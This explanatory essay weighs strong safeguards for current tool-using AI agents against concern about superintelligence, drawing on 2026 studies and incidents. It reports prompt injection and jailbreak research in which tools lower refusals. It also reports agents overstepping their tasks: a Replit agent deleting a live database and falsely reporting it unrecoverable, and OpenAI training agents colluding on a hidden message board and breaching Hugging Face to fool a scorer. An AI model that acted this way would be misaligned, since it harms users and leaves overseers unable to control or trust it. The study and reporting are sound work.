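# Safeguards for Today's Tool-Using AI Agents and the Concern about Superintelligence

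## What language-model agents are and how they differ from superintelligence

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot lets people exchange typed messages with such a model. In an AI agent, the model runs in a loop where it chooses an action, carries it out through tools such as a web browser or an email account, and uses the result to choose the next action. Companies now sell agents that write software, fill in forms, update customer records and file expenses.

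An agent's mistakes can affect the world directly, whereas a chatbot's pass through a person who may notice them first. Engineers and governments have therefore proposed many ways to limit what agents can do. The strong ones restrict an agent even when the agent or its user would prefer otherwise, which makes it somewhat less useful. People disagree about whether that tradeoff is justified today, partly because much of the worry about AI is instead about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No such system exists, and one might take that as a reason to wait. An opposite complaint is that concern about superintelligence draws attention, money or law away from the agents already in use.

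Experts disagree about what counts as an agent. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In their account, a system's agency increases with how complex its goals are, how open-ended its environment is, how independently it plans and adapts, and how much it acts directly instead of advising someone who acts. A system that carries out a cyber intrusion acts more directly than a chatbot that advises a hacker, even if both run on the same model.

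### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's goal, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as run a command. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the surrounding software does this, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control then passes to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

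The agent plans within the same cycle, and each result can change the plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of the company's model Claude submitting receipts from a business trip. The plan is to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorize the expense and submit it. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude has no information about the cap, so it pauses to request permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then uses the policy to continue.

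An agent has several parts, and each can fail while the others work as intended. The model produces the text and makes the choices. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions. Earlier writing calls it scaffolding. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, where the task takes place. Tools are the programs and services that the harness can use at the model's request.

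An agent's memory is more limited than the word suggests. In Codex, the model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the conversation history each time. That history has to fit within the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle in one request. Bolin explains that when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Any detail missing from that version is lost unless the agent looks it up again.

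An agent's permissions can be stated in its prompt or enforced by a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps a program's actions from reaching other systems. The Codex prompt describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first. This text influences the model, but only the sandbox can block its actions. The Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

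### A calendar agent, step by step

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that combines these parts to resolve scheduling conflicts whenever someone edits a calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. Models are already sold for this kind of work. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists organizing a user's calendar among the chores its model can take over.

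In the case that Doshi and colleagues imagine, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to one the next day. A meeting with a colleague, Bob, already occupies that hour. Run through the loop, the task goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model its goal, which is to resolve the conflict and notify the people affected. So loose a goal leaves open which events matter most.
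2. The model calls `list_events`, and the harness returns everything, including the title of the medical appointment. That title now sits in the prompt, where it can influence all that the model writes afterwards. So can anything an outsider has written into an invitation, which is one opening for prompt injection, the planting of text so that an agent follows an outsider's instructions.
3. The model plans to move the meeting with Bob to three o'clock. It could have misjudged and postponed something urgent.
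4. The agent asks the user whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The user has now approved a new time. The question contained nothing about what the email would say.
5. The model calls `update_event`. An error in this call could overwrite or delete the wrong entry.
6. The model calls `send_email` to explain the change, and the explanation discloses the appointment to colleagues.
7. The model reports that it has resolved the conflict, which is true.

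No attacker was involved, no tool malfunctioned, and the agent made only calls it had permission to make. The user had even consented along the way. According to Doshi and colleagues, the danger comes from combining tools, where the output of one tool flows into the model, which then selects another tool and writes its input. Someone can move a meeting back to its original time, but can't undo Bob's having read an email. The case is hypothetical, but it doesn't require an unusually capable model.

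### How far present agents are from superintelligence

Agents built on language models became widely known in 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI added software to a chatbot's model and gave it goals to pursue. Toner and colleagues report that these agents got stuck far more often than they succeeded. At the workshop in May 2024, participants asked a newer agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps in a row only about 36% of the time. But by early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could finish about half of software tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though the margin of error ran from 5.3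 to 66 hours. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

None of this amounts to superintelligence, which is also distinct from artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, the company said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. A superintelligence would have to outperform the best humans by a wide margin at virtually every cognitive task.

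Present systems fall short of superintelligence most plainly in their range. They already outperform nearly everyone in parts of mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. They do less well at work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes new tests published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff then scored. The staff found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training partly explains this unevenness. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises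 and receives a score, works best where software can check the answer, as it can in code and mathematics.

Agents' reliability in daily work is also uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research assignments of two to four hours without human help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Both figures had at least doubled since March. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

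Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI observes in its own work. The gap is real but less damning than the title suggests, because METR builds its benchmark from self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success and has itself found that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam's comparison does show that a benchmark figure in hours is not the length of job an agent can take over in an office.

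### Ability, autonomy and access

Superintelligence is a level of ability, whereas whether a model is an agent depends on how software uses it. A superintelligent model that only answered questions would take little direct action, and the systems of 2023 were agents even though they were barely competent. To judge what an agent might do, one needs to know two things besides its ability.

Ability is what a system can accomplish when it tries. METR usually measures it with the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended, which is how people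 often read it. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Half of all stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, but it should have come in jumps if rising ability were the only cause. Some of it seems to come from users' habits. Newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. *Measuring AI Agent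 Autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, goes further in separating autonomy from ability, scoring autonomy by inspecting the code that runs an agent, without testing the agent.

An agent's access consists of the data it can read, the accounts it can use and the changes it can make. Anthropic notes that the same agent poses different risks on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. Users can also set access for each action, for instance by always letting Claude read a calendar but requiring approval before it sends an invitation. Most access in use so far appears fairly low-risk. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and that only 0.8%, though still about 8,000 calls, were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and the sample covers only Anthropic's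 customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

If the calendar agent runs on a modest model but can read every event and email anyone, it can send a diagnosis to a whole department. If it runs on the strongest model available, but a tool that returns only free and busy hours replaces `list_events`, it will probably schedule better and will have no diagnosis to leak. A modest model with wide access can therefore do more harm than a stronger model with narrow access. A better model makes some mistakes less often, but the harm a mistake can do depends on the agent's access, and how far it goes before someone notices depends on the agent's autonomy.

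A model with no tools can still do harm through what readers do with its answers. A model can also use its abilities to gain access it was not given, and limits that exist only as instructions work only while the model follows them. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the released product's safeguards, while Astra never did.

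### Three meanings of "near-term"

Discussions of AI risk often contrast "near-term" problems with distant ones, but "near-term" has three meanings that are easily confused. It can describe a risk that will arrive soon, a risk supported by good evidence rather than speculation, or a risk from systems at present levels of ability, regardless of what follows them or when.

Defining "near-term" by date has become difficult. Some forecasters now expect superhuman AI within about two years, and if they are right, superintelligence is also near-term and the contrast between the two disappears. Naam argues that such forecasts rest on misleading charts. A definition of near-term safeguards should not depend on settling this disagreement.

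The quality of the evidence also does not distinguish present risks from future ones. The calendar leak is an invented example, although it involves the kind of agent companies already sell. The growth of METR's time horizons is a measured trend, but much of the interest in it concerns systems that do not yet exist.

Defined by ability, a near-term safeguard is a measure meant for agents at present levels of ability, whether or not superintelligence is close. Tests on existing agents and incidents involving them can show whether such a measure works, and people who disagree about the future can still agree on the result. But present levels of ability keep rising. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by the estimates that Cotra cites, its time horizon was more than twice as long. A safeguard that passed its tests with the older model would have needed testing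 again with the newer one.

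## The case for strong safeguards before superintelligence

The case for restricting agents now needs no forecast about superintelligence. It has four premises:

1. Present agents can do serious or irreversible harm.
2. They sometimes will, whether by error, by misalignment (pursuing aims or using means that their developers and users did not intend) or because an outsider has hijacked them.
3. The harm grows with an agent's access and autonomy, and does not wait for superintelligence.
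4. Safeguards reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four claims are true, anyone who runs agents has reason to adopt strong safeguards, even if superintelligence never arrives. The argument does not imply that governments should require these safeguards or that every agent needs the same ones.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) stated the concern in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, when AutoGPT was only months old. They urged researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms to anticipate harms from agents instead of waiting to document them. Like Toner and colleagues after them, they treated agency as a matter of degree. They expected more agentic systems to spread even without technical breakthroughs, because automation is profitable and armed forces fear falling behind. They answered the objection that companies would hold back software that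 often fails by arguing that hype and investment would outweigh the failures. The market for agents has since largely proved them right. They also insisted that the people who build and run software are no less responsible for it when it is called an agent.

### Whether present agents can do serious harm, and will

An agent can do whatever its tools allow. One that can pay invoices can pay the wrong person, and one that can delete files can delete the only copy. Agents with such dangerous access need safeguards. The best objection is that few agents have it. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, so strong safeguards would be unnecessary for most agents. This is a good reason to limit safeguards to the agents with dangerous access.

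It is harder to judge whether agents will actually do harm, because the most alarming figures come from tests that researchers designed to provoke failure. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) acknowledge this about their own experiment and expect its violation rates to be higher than those in routine use. Newer models also behave better on some tests, as Astra did when OpenAI tested whether models stay within their authorized target.

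But the premise requires only that the rate stay above zero, because agents take so many actions. Averages over ordinary use are also a poor guide to hijacking, because an attacker looks for the conditions in which an agent fails. And in incidents in 2026, agents overstepped their tasks outside of tests.

### What access to tools does to a model's conduct

A wrong action can do more harm when an agent has more access, which is nearly self-evident. Access might also make wrong actions more likely by changing how the model responds to requests it would otherwise refuse. Several groups tested this second possibility in 2026.

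In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, while turning them from chatbots into agents one step at a time. In conversation, the models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests. Telling the models that they were agents changed little. Showing them descriptions of relevant tools, while still asking for an answer in prose, lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Telling them to use the tools brought the total drop to between 16 and 84 points. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from refusing 94% of requests to 10%.

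The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it took a stronger sign of harm to make them refuse. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, because another model judged the conversational answers, while a program searched for tool calls in the other conditions.

In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of one set of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% with an agent's full prompt. Pan and colleagues traced much of this change to the rigid, code-like format in which agents usually receive their tool descriptions. They scored how well the model's internal state separated harmful from harmless requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.927 in the chatbot to 0.740 with the full agent prompt, and most of that fall came from the tool descriptions. Rewriting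 these as plain text brought the score back to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense barely helped. The format may have this effect because in training it usually accompanies an instruction to act.

A model can refuse a request in words and still attempt the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) ran six leading models of the time through 17,420 simulated workplace tasks. Most of the requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training. In some runs, the model made the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorized. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the prompt as a manipulation and decided not to go along with it. It then tried to read four live passwords and keys, reasoning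 that the access controls would decide whether it could, and the controls blocked it.

Every run in that experiment included tools, so it can't show that tools made the models worse. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on each harmful request, once in plain chat and once with tools. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Command R's low figure partly reflects how rarely it used them. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the change in wording may explain some of the difference. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same split between written refusal and action using plain harmful requests, and found that training models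 on written refusals did not reliably prevent the calls.

Yu and colleagues tested AI agents on following a rule instead of refusing a harmful request. The agents handled bank transfers under a policy that capped each one at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. Over 1,500 runs, they tested two older models, each with and without a working transfer tool. With the tool, Llama 3.1 70B broke the policy in 63% of the simplest cases, and in 85% of those where the user called the transfer an internal adjustment. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0% and 76%.

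The abstract reports perfect compliance without tools, but without tools the models had no way to make a forbidden transfer. It is fairer to compare what the models did with tools to what they advised in writing without them. Llama's advice never broke the policy. Mistral's advice broke it in 18% of cases that needed arithmetic, compared with 57% when it could act. In cases presented as emergencies, Mistral broke the policy 18% of the time both when it gave advice and when it could act.

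The strongest evidence that the effect is small comes from *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 image-reading models, including several of the leading commercial ones, on three sets of harmful requests. Giving the models tools for zooming, labelling, reading text and running code raised the rate of failed refusals in every model on every set, but only by 5.7 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image had the same effect as a real one, so calling a tool seems to matter more than what it returns. Repeating the original request just before the answer reduced the failures. However, the experiment doesn't show how often strong models take harmful actions, because the tools only helped a model examine an image and the harm was in its written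 answer.

These results show that chat tests are a poor predictor of how an agent will behave. The largest drops in safety come from small or older models, so the results don't show that every model becomes drastically less safe once it has tools. But being larger doesn't reliably protect a model. In the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, Qwen3 32B lost more of its refusals than the 8B version did.

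The premise can still hold even if better training removes the effect. A model that fails to refuse 15% of harmful requests in chat gives bad advice that someone still has to carry out. With the right tools, it carries out those requests itself. None of this requires superintelligence, and Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop.

### What a safeguard is worth

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends partly on the losses it prevents, which can be estimated without any assumptions about superintelligence. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 does harm, which makes ten harms a day. A safeguard that stops 90% of them prevents nine. If the average harm costs $5,000, the safeguard saves $45,000 a day, or 4.5 cents per action, and it pays for itself if it costs less than that. In general, a safeguard pays for itself if its cost per action is less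 than the rate of harm times the share of harms it stops times the average loss.

Rare, very large losses can change the result. Suppose also that one action in a billion causes a loss of $100 million. Such a loss would happen only about once every 1,000 days, but it would add an average of 10 cents per action, twice as much as the ordinary harms.

| Assumptions | Most the safeguard can cost per action |
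|---|---|
| Ordinary harms of $5,000, 90% stopped | 4.5 cents |
| Ordinary harms of only $50, 90% stopped | 0.045 cents |
| Rare losses added, 90% of both stopped | 13.5 cents |
| Rare losses added, but only 10% of those stopped | 5.5 cents |

The company would have about a 69% chance of going a year without a rare loss, so its own records would be a bad guide to the risk. It may also have little financial reason to prevent these losses. If a firm worth $10 million causes a $100 million loss, it can lose at most $10 million, and customers and strangers bear the rest. Stopping 90% of the rare losses would therefore be worth only 0.9 cents an action to the firm, instead of 9 cents.

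The objection to the fourth premise is that real safeguards stop too little harm or too much legitimate work. The evidence on the first point is fairly good. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that checked each call against fixed rules and blocked forbidden ones. With ordinary instructions, it cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models tried to make forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection lasts only while the software is running and recognizes the call. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions takes little effort, and it raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. But reminders work better in some models than others. For requests refused in chat, Gupta and colleagues found that a reminder cut unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23%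 in Mistral 7B.

The more serious problem is that safeguards can stop agents from doing harmless tasks. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that first asks the model to judge the request with the tool descriptions in plain text, and lets the agent start only if the model approves. Across four models, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of planted instructions from 25.6% to 2.5%. But the figures for one test imply that correct handling of harmless requests fell from about 98% to about 89%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the safeguard preserves the agent's ability to do its tasks, since overall accuracy on that test rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, but that accuracy includes correct refusals of harmful requests, which make up half the test.

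In the example above, a safeguard that wrongly stopped 9% of harmless actions would use up the budget of 4.5 cents per action if each false alarm cost 50 cents, and interrupting an employee costs more than that. If all ten daily harms came from the 0.8% of actions that cannot be undone, the company could check only those and spend up to about $5.60 on each, enough for a few minutes of a person's attention. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for safeguards on risky access than for safeguards on everything an agent does.

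### A ban on full autonomy, or graded safeguards

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue against developing the most autonomous agents. They rank autonomy by how much the model determines the steps a program takes.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
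| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How functions run, including the choice of tool and inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

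The calendar agent described earlier is a multi-step agent. Developers determine what code agents at or below that level can run, so they can, for example, cut off an agent's contact with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code could cause breaches that no developer foresaw, or override the limits meant to contain it.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values change as people hand over control to AI agents. They found that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow, while both the benefits and risks for efficiency can grow. They concluded that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

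The argument draws on published literature and product descriptions and does not measure how much each level of autonomy adds to the risk. Its weak point is that it defines full autonomy in two ways. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code, which Codex and Claude Code do routinely. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt a programming agent confined to a sandbox. A ban based on the first definition would cover products that many people find useful, while a ban based on the second would cover only agents without effective limits, which few would defend.

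The levels also don't account for what an agent can access. A multi-step agent connected to a bank account can empty it, while a code-writing agent in a sealed sandbox can do little more than waste computing time. Scales also differ, so a rule that referred to "level five" would mean something quite different on each. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has five levels too, but its highest is an agent with lasting goals and human values, and it places AutoGPT on the third.

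Graded safeguards avoid these difficulties by matching restrictions to what an agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. Mitchell and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests, since they favour semi-autonomous agents and ask for reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

A ban has one advantage: a simple rule is harder to weaken gradually. Graded limits can loosen through habit, as they seem to among experienced Claude Code users, who more often let the agent run without manual approval. But bans have to hold against strong incentives, and Chan and colleagues doubted that a total ban on highly autonomous military systems would be easy to introduce or maintain. For commercial agents, graded safeguards seem the better choice, provided they include one absolute rule that an agent must not be able to remove its own limits.

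### Catastrophe from accumulated harms

The arithmetic above treats harms as separate events, each with a fixed value. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual scenario, called decisive, a misaligned superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly. Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative path, in which many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until society collapses from a shock that a healthier one would have survived.

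In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment have left societies fragile. A cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

For the accumulative path to lead to catastrophe, harms would have to reinforce one another across different parts of society and arrive faster than institutions could repair the damage. A large enough shock would have to come while those institutions were weak, and the collapse would have to be permanent. Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by pointing to how tightly connected the modern world is, as COVID-19 demonstrated. The pandemic is good evidence that a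 crisis can spread everywhere, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedbacks and validate the models against history and experiments. For now, the accumulative path is a coherent hypothesis with little direct evidence.

If it is right, the cost of each harm rises with the number of earlier harms, and a fixed $5,000 is too low. But safeguards on agents would address only part of the problem, since a sandbox does nothing about unemployment or state surveillance. Checking actions one at a time would also miss some gradual harms. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States, though no individual rent would have looked alarming. To catch such patterns, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one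 sector and share their data, much as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole financial system.

### The case against strong safeguards

The most immediate drawback of a safeguard is that it can stop an agent from doing useful work. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a tension between agents that refuse too much to be useful and agents that comply when they shouldn't. The lost work is easy to overlook because nobody reports the tasks an agent never attempted. Agents should also be compared with whoever would do the work instead. If clerks make more mistakes than an agent, a safeguard that makes an office go back to using clerks increases harm. This is a strong argument against indiscriminate restrictions, but it is weaker where organizations already restrict people. For instance, if large payments require a second signature, an agent making them can wait for one too.

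Safeguards can also conflict with one another. Toner and colleagues note that many ways of making agents visible and controllable are in tension with privacy and security. For example, a complete log of what the calendar agent read would contain the medical appointment.

A second worry is that rules written now will be wrong. Toner and colleagues judged in 2024 that methods for assessing what agents could do were very limited. If a government had then required every model to pass a refusal test in chat, developers could have met the standard with models that still made the forbidden tool calls. The 2026 experiments strengthen this objection, but it applies mainly to laws that prescribe a technique. A company can replace a safeguard a month after adopting it, and a law can specify an outcome, such as that no agent deletes customer records without approval, while leaving the method open. Existing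 law on contracts, negligence and the responsibility of employers and other principals will also settle some disputes without new rules, although Toner and colleagues expect arguments over how to apply it to software.

Fixed costs would be hardest on small developers. Suppose, again for illustration, that building and auditing a safeguard costs $200,000 a year. A developer whose agents take a million actions a day would pay about a twentieth of a cent an action. One whose agents take 2,000 actions a day would pay 27 cents an action, six times what the safeguard is worth in the earlier example. Strict requirements could therefore leave the market to large companies. Exempting small developers would solve this but put their customers at risk, since an agent with access to a bank account is no safer when a small firm builds it. A better remedy is for the companies that supply models and harnesses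 to build in the expensive protections, so that many developers share the cost.

Finally, one might argue that ordinary security practice is enough. Engineers have long given programs only the access they need, isolated untrusted code, kept logs and made backups. Much of what is called agent safety consists of these practices, and an organization that neglects them would gain little from more exotic measures. Su and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that access controls and filters won't suffice and that safety must come from an agent's own reasoning about risk. Their proposed architecture would have to be shown to work in practice. In the meantime, there is a reason to keep external limits, because models can do with tools what they refuse to do in words.

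Ordinary practice does fall short in controlling how an agent combines its actions. Access controls generally specify which actions a program may take, on the assumption that its code determines how it will combine them. An agent chooses the combination as it runs, influenced by whatever it has just read. This is how the calendar agent leaked a diagnosis. Narrower access would have prevented the leak, but an agent that must both read confidential material and write to outsiders needs some check on what confidential information it sends out.

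## Harm by agents that overstep their task

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has attacked it or asked it for anything harmful. It may do more than its user authorized in order to finish its task. Most of the cases that companies have described in detail occurred in tests, but the problem also occurs in ordinary use.

### Accidents in ordinary use

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which writes software from customers' descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

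The instruction to change nothing was text in a prompt and did not restrict the agent's access to the live database. Another customer might have believed the agent's false report and given up on recovering the data, which would have made the loss permanent.

Anthropic has seen milder cases. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 in rare cases sent unauthorized emails to complete a task. In pilot use inside Anthropic, the model also aggressively collected authentication tokens, which give software access to an account.

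Accounts of individual incidents are more common than measured rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in Anthropic's automated monitoring, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures include only the cases the monitoring recognized. At a million responses a day, they would still allow up to 100 detected evasions and two detected transfers daily. The risk per task is higher than the risk per response because a long task can take hundreds of responses. If evasions were spread evenly, a task with 200 responses would have up to a 2% chance of including a detected one.

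In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the company had identified 53 instances. The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training, and the links were not publicly listed. OpenAI had most of the images removed, but some were still online when it disclosed the leak. The agents were in OpenAI's internal training and testing, so the leak doesn't show how often the agents that customers use do this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that agents also read US Census data with public keys and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

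Incident counts show that agents do overstep their tasks, but they can't give a rate without the number of tasks that agents attempted. The counts are also only a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. When Anthropic contacted two organizations whose systems Claude had broken into, neither had noticed. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that, according to OpenAI, the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected AI behavior, particularly when it falls short of a conventional security breach.

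Reports may also rise suddenly because companies are looking harder for incidents. Most of the incidents described below became known within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, because one company's disclosure led another to check its records. One incident found that way had happened in January.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The most serious known case began with an office task. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 8, 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get out through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and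 added their own, until the service had become a message board.

Over the next two months, OpenAI had several chances to see what was happening.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Exchanged notes and found a way onto the internet | One team noticed around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service during a hacking test | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
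| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| July 19–21 | Had finished the attack | Detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected anything. The delay was partly organizational. The responders who handled the alert in June found the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

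Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used the new message board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

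The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They ran on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The internal model drove most of the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks, again by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check their methods too, so they looked for a way to fool it.

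Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks. In both accounts, the attack was a means to a passing score and did not come from hostility toward Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level control of one computing cluster and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

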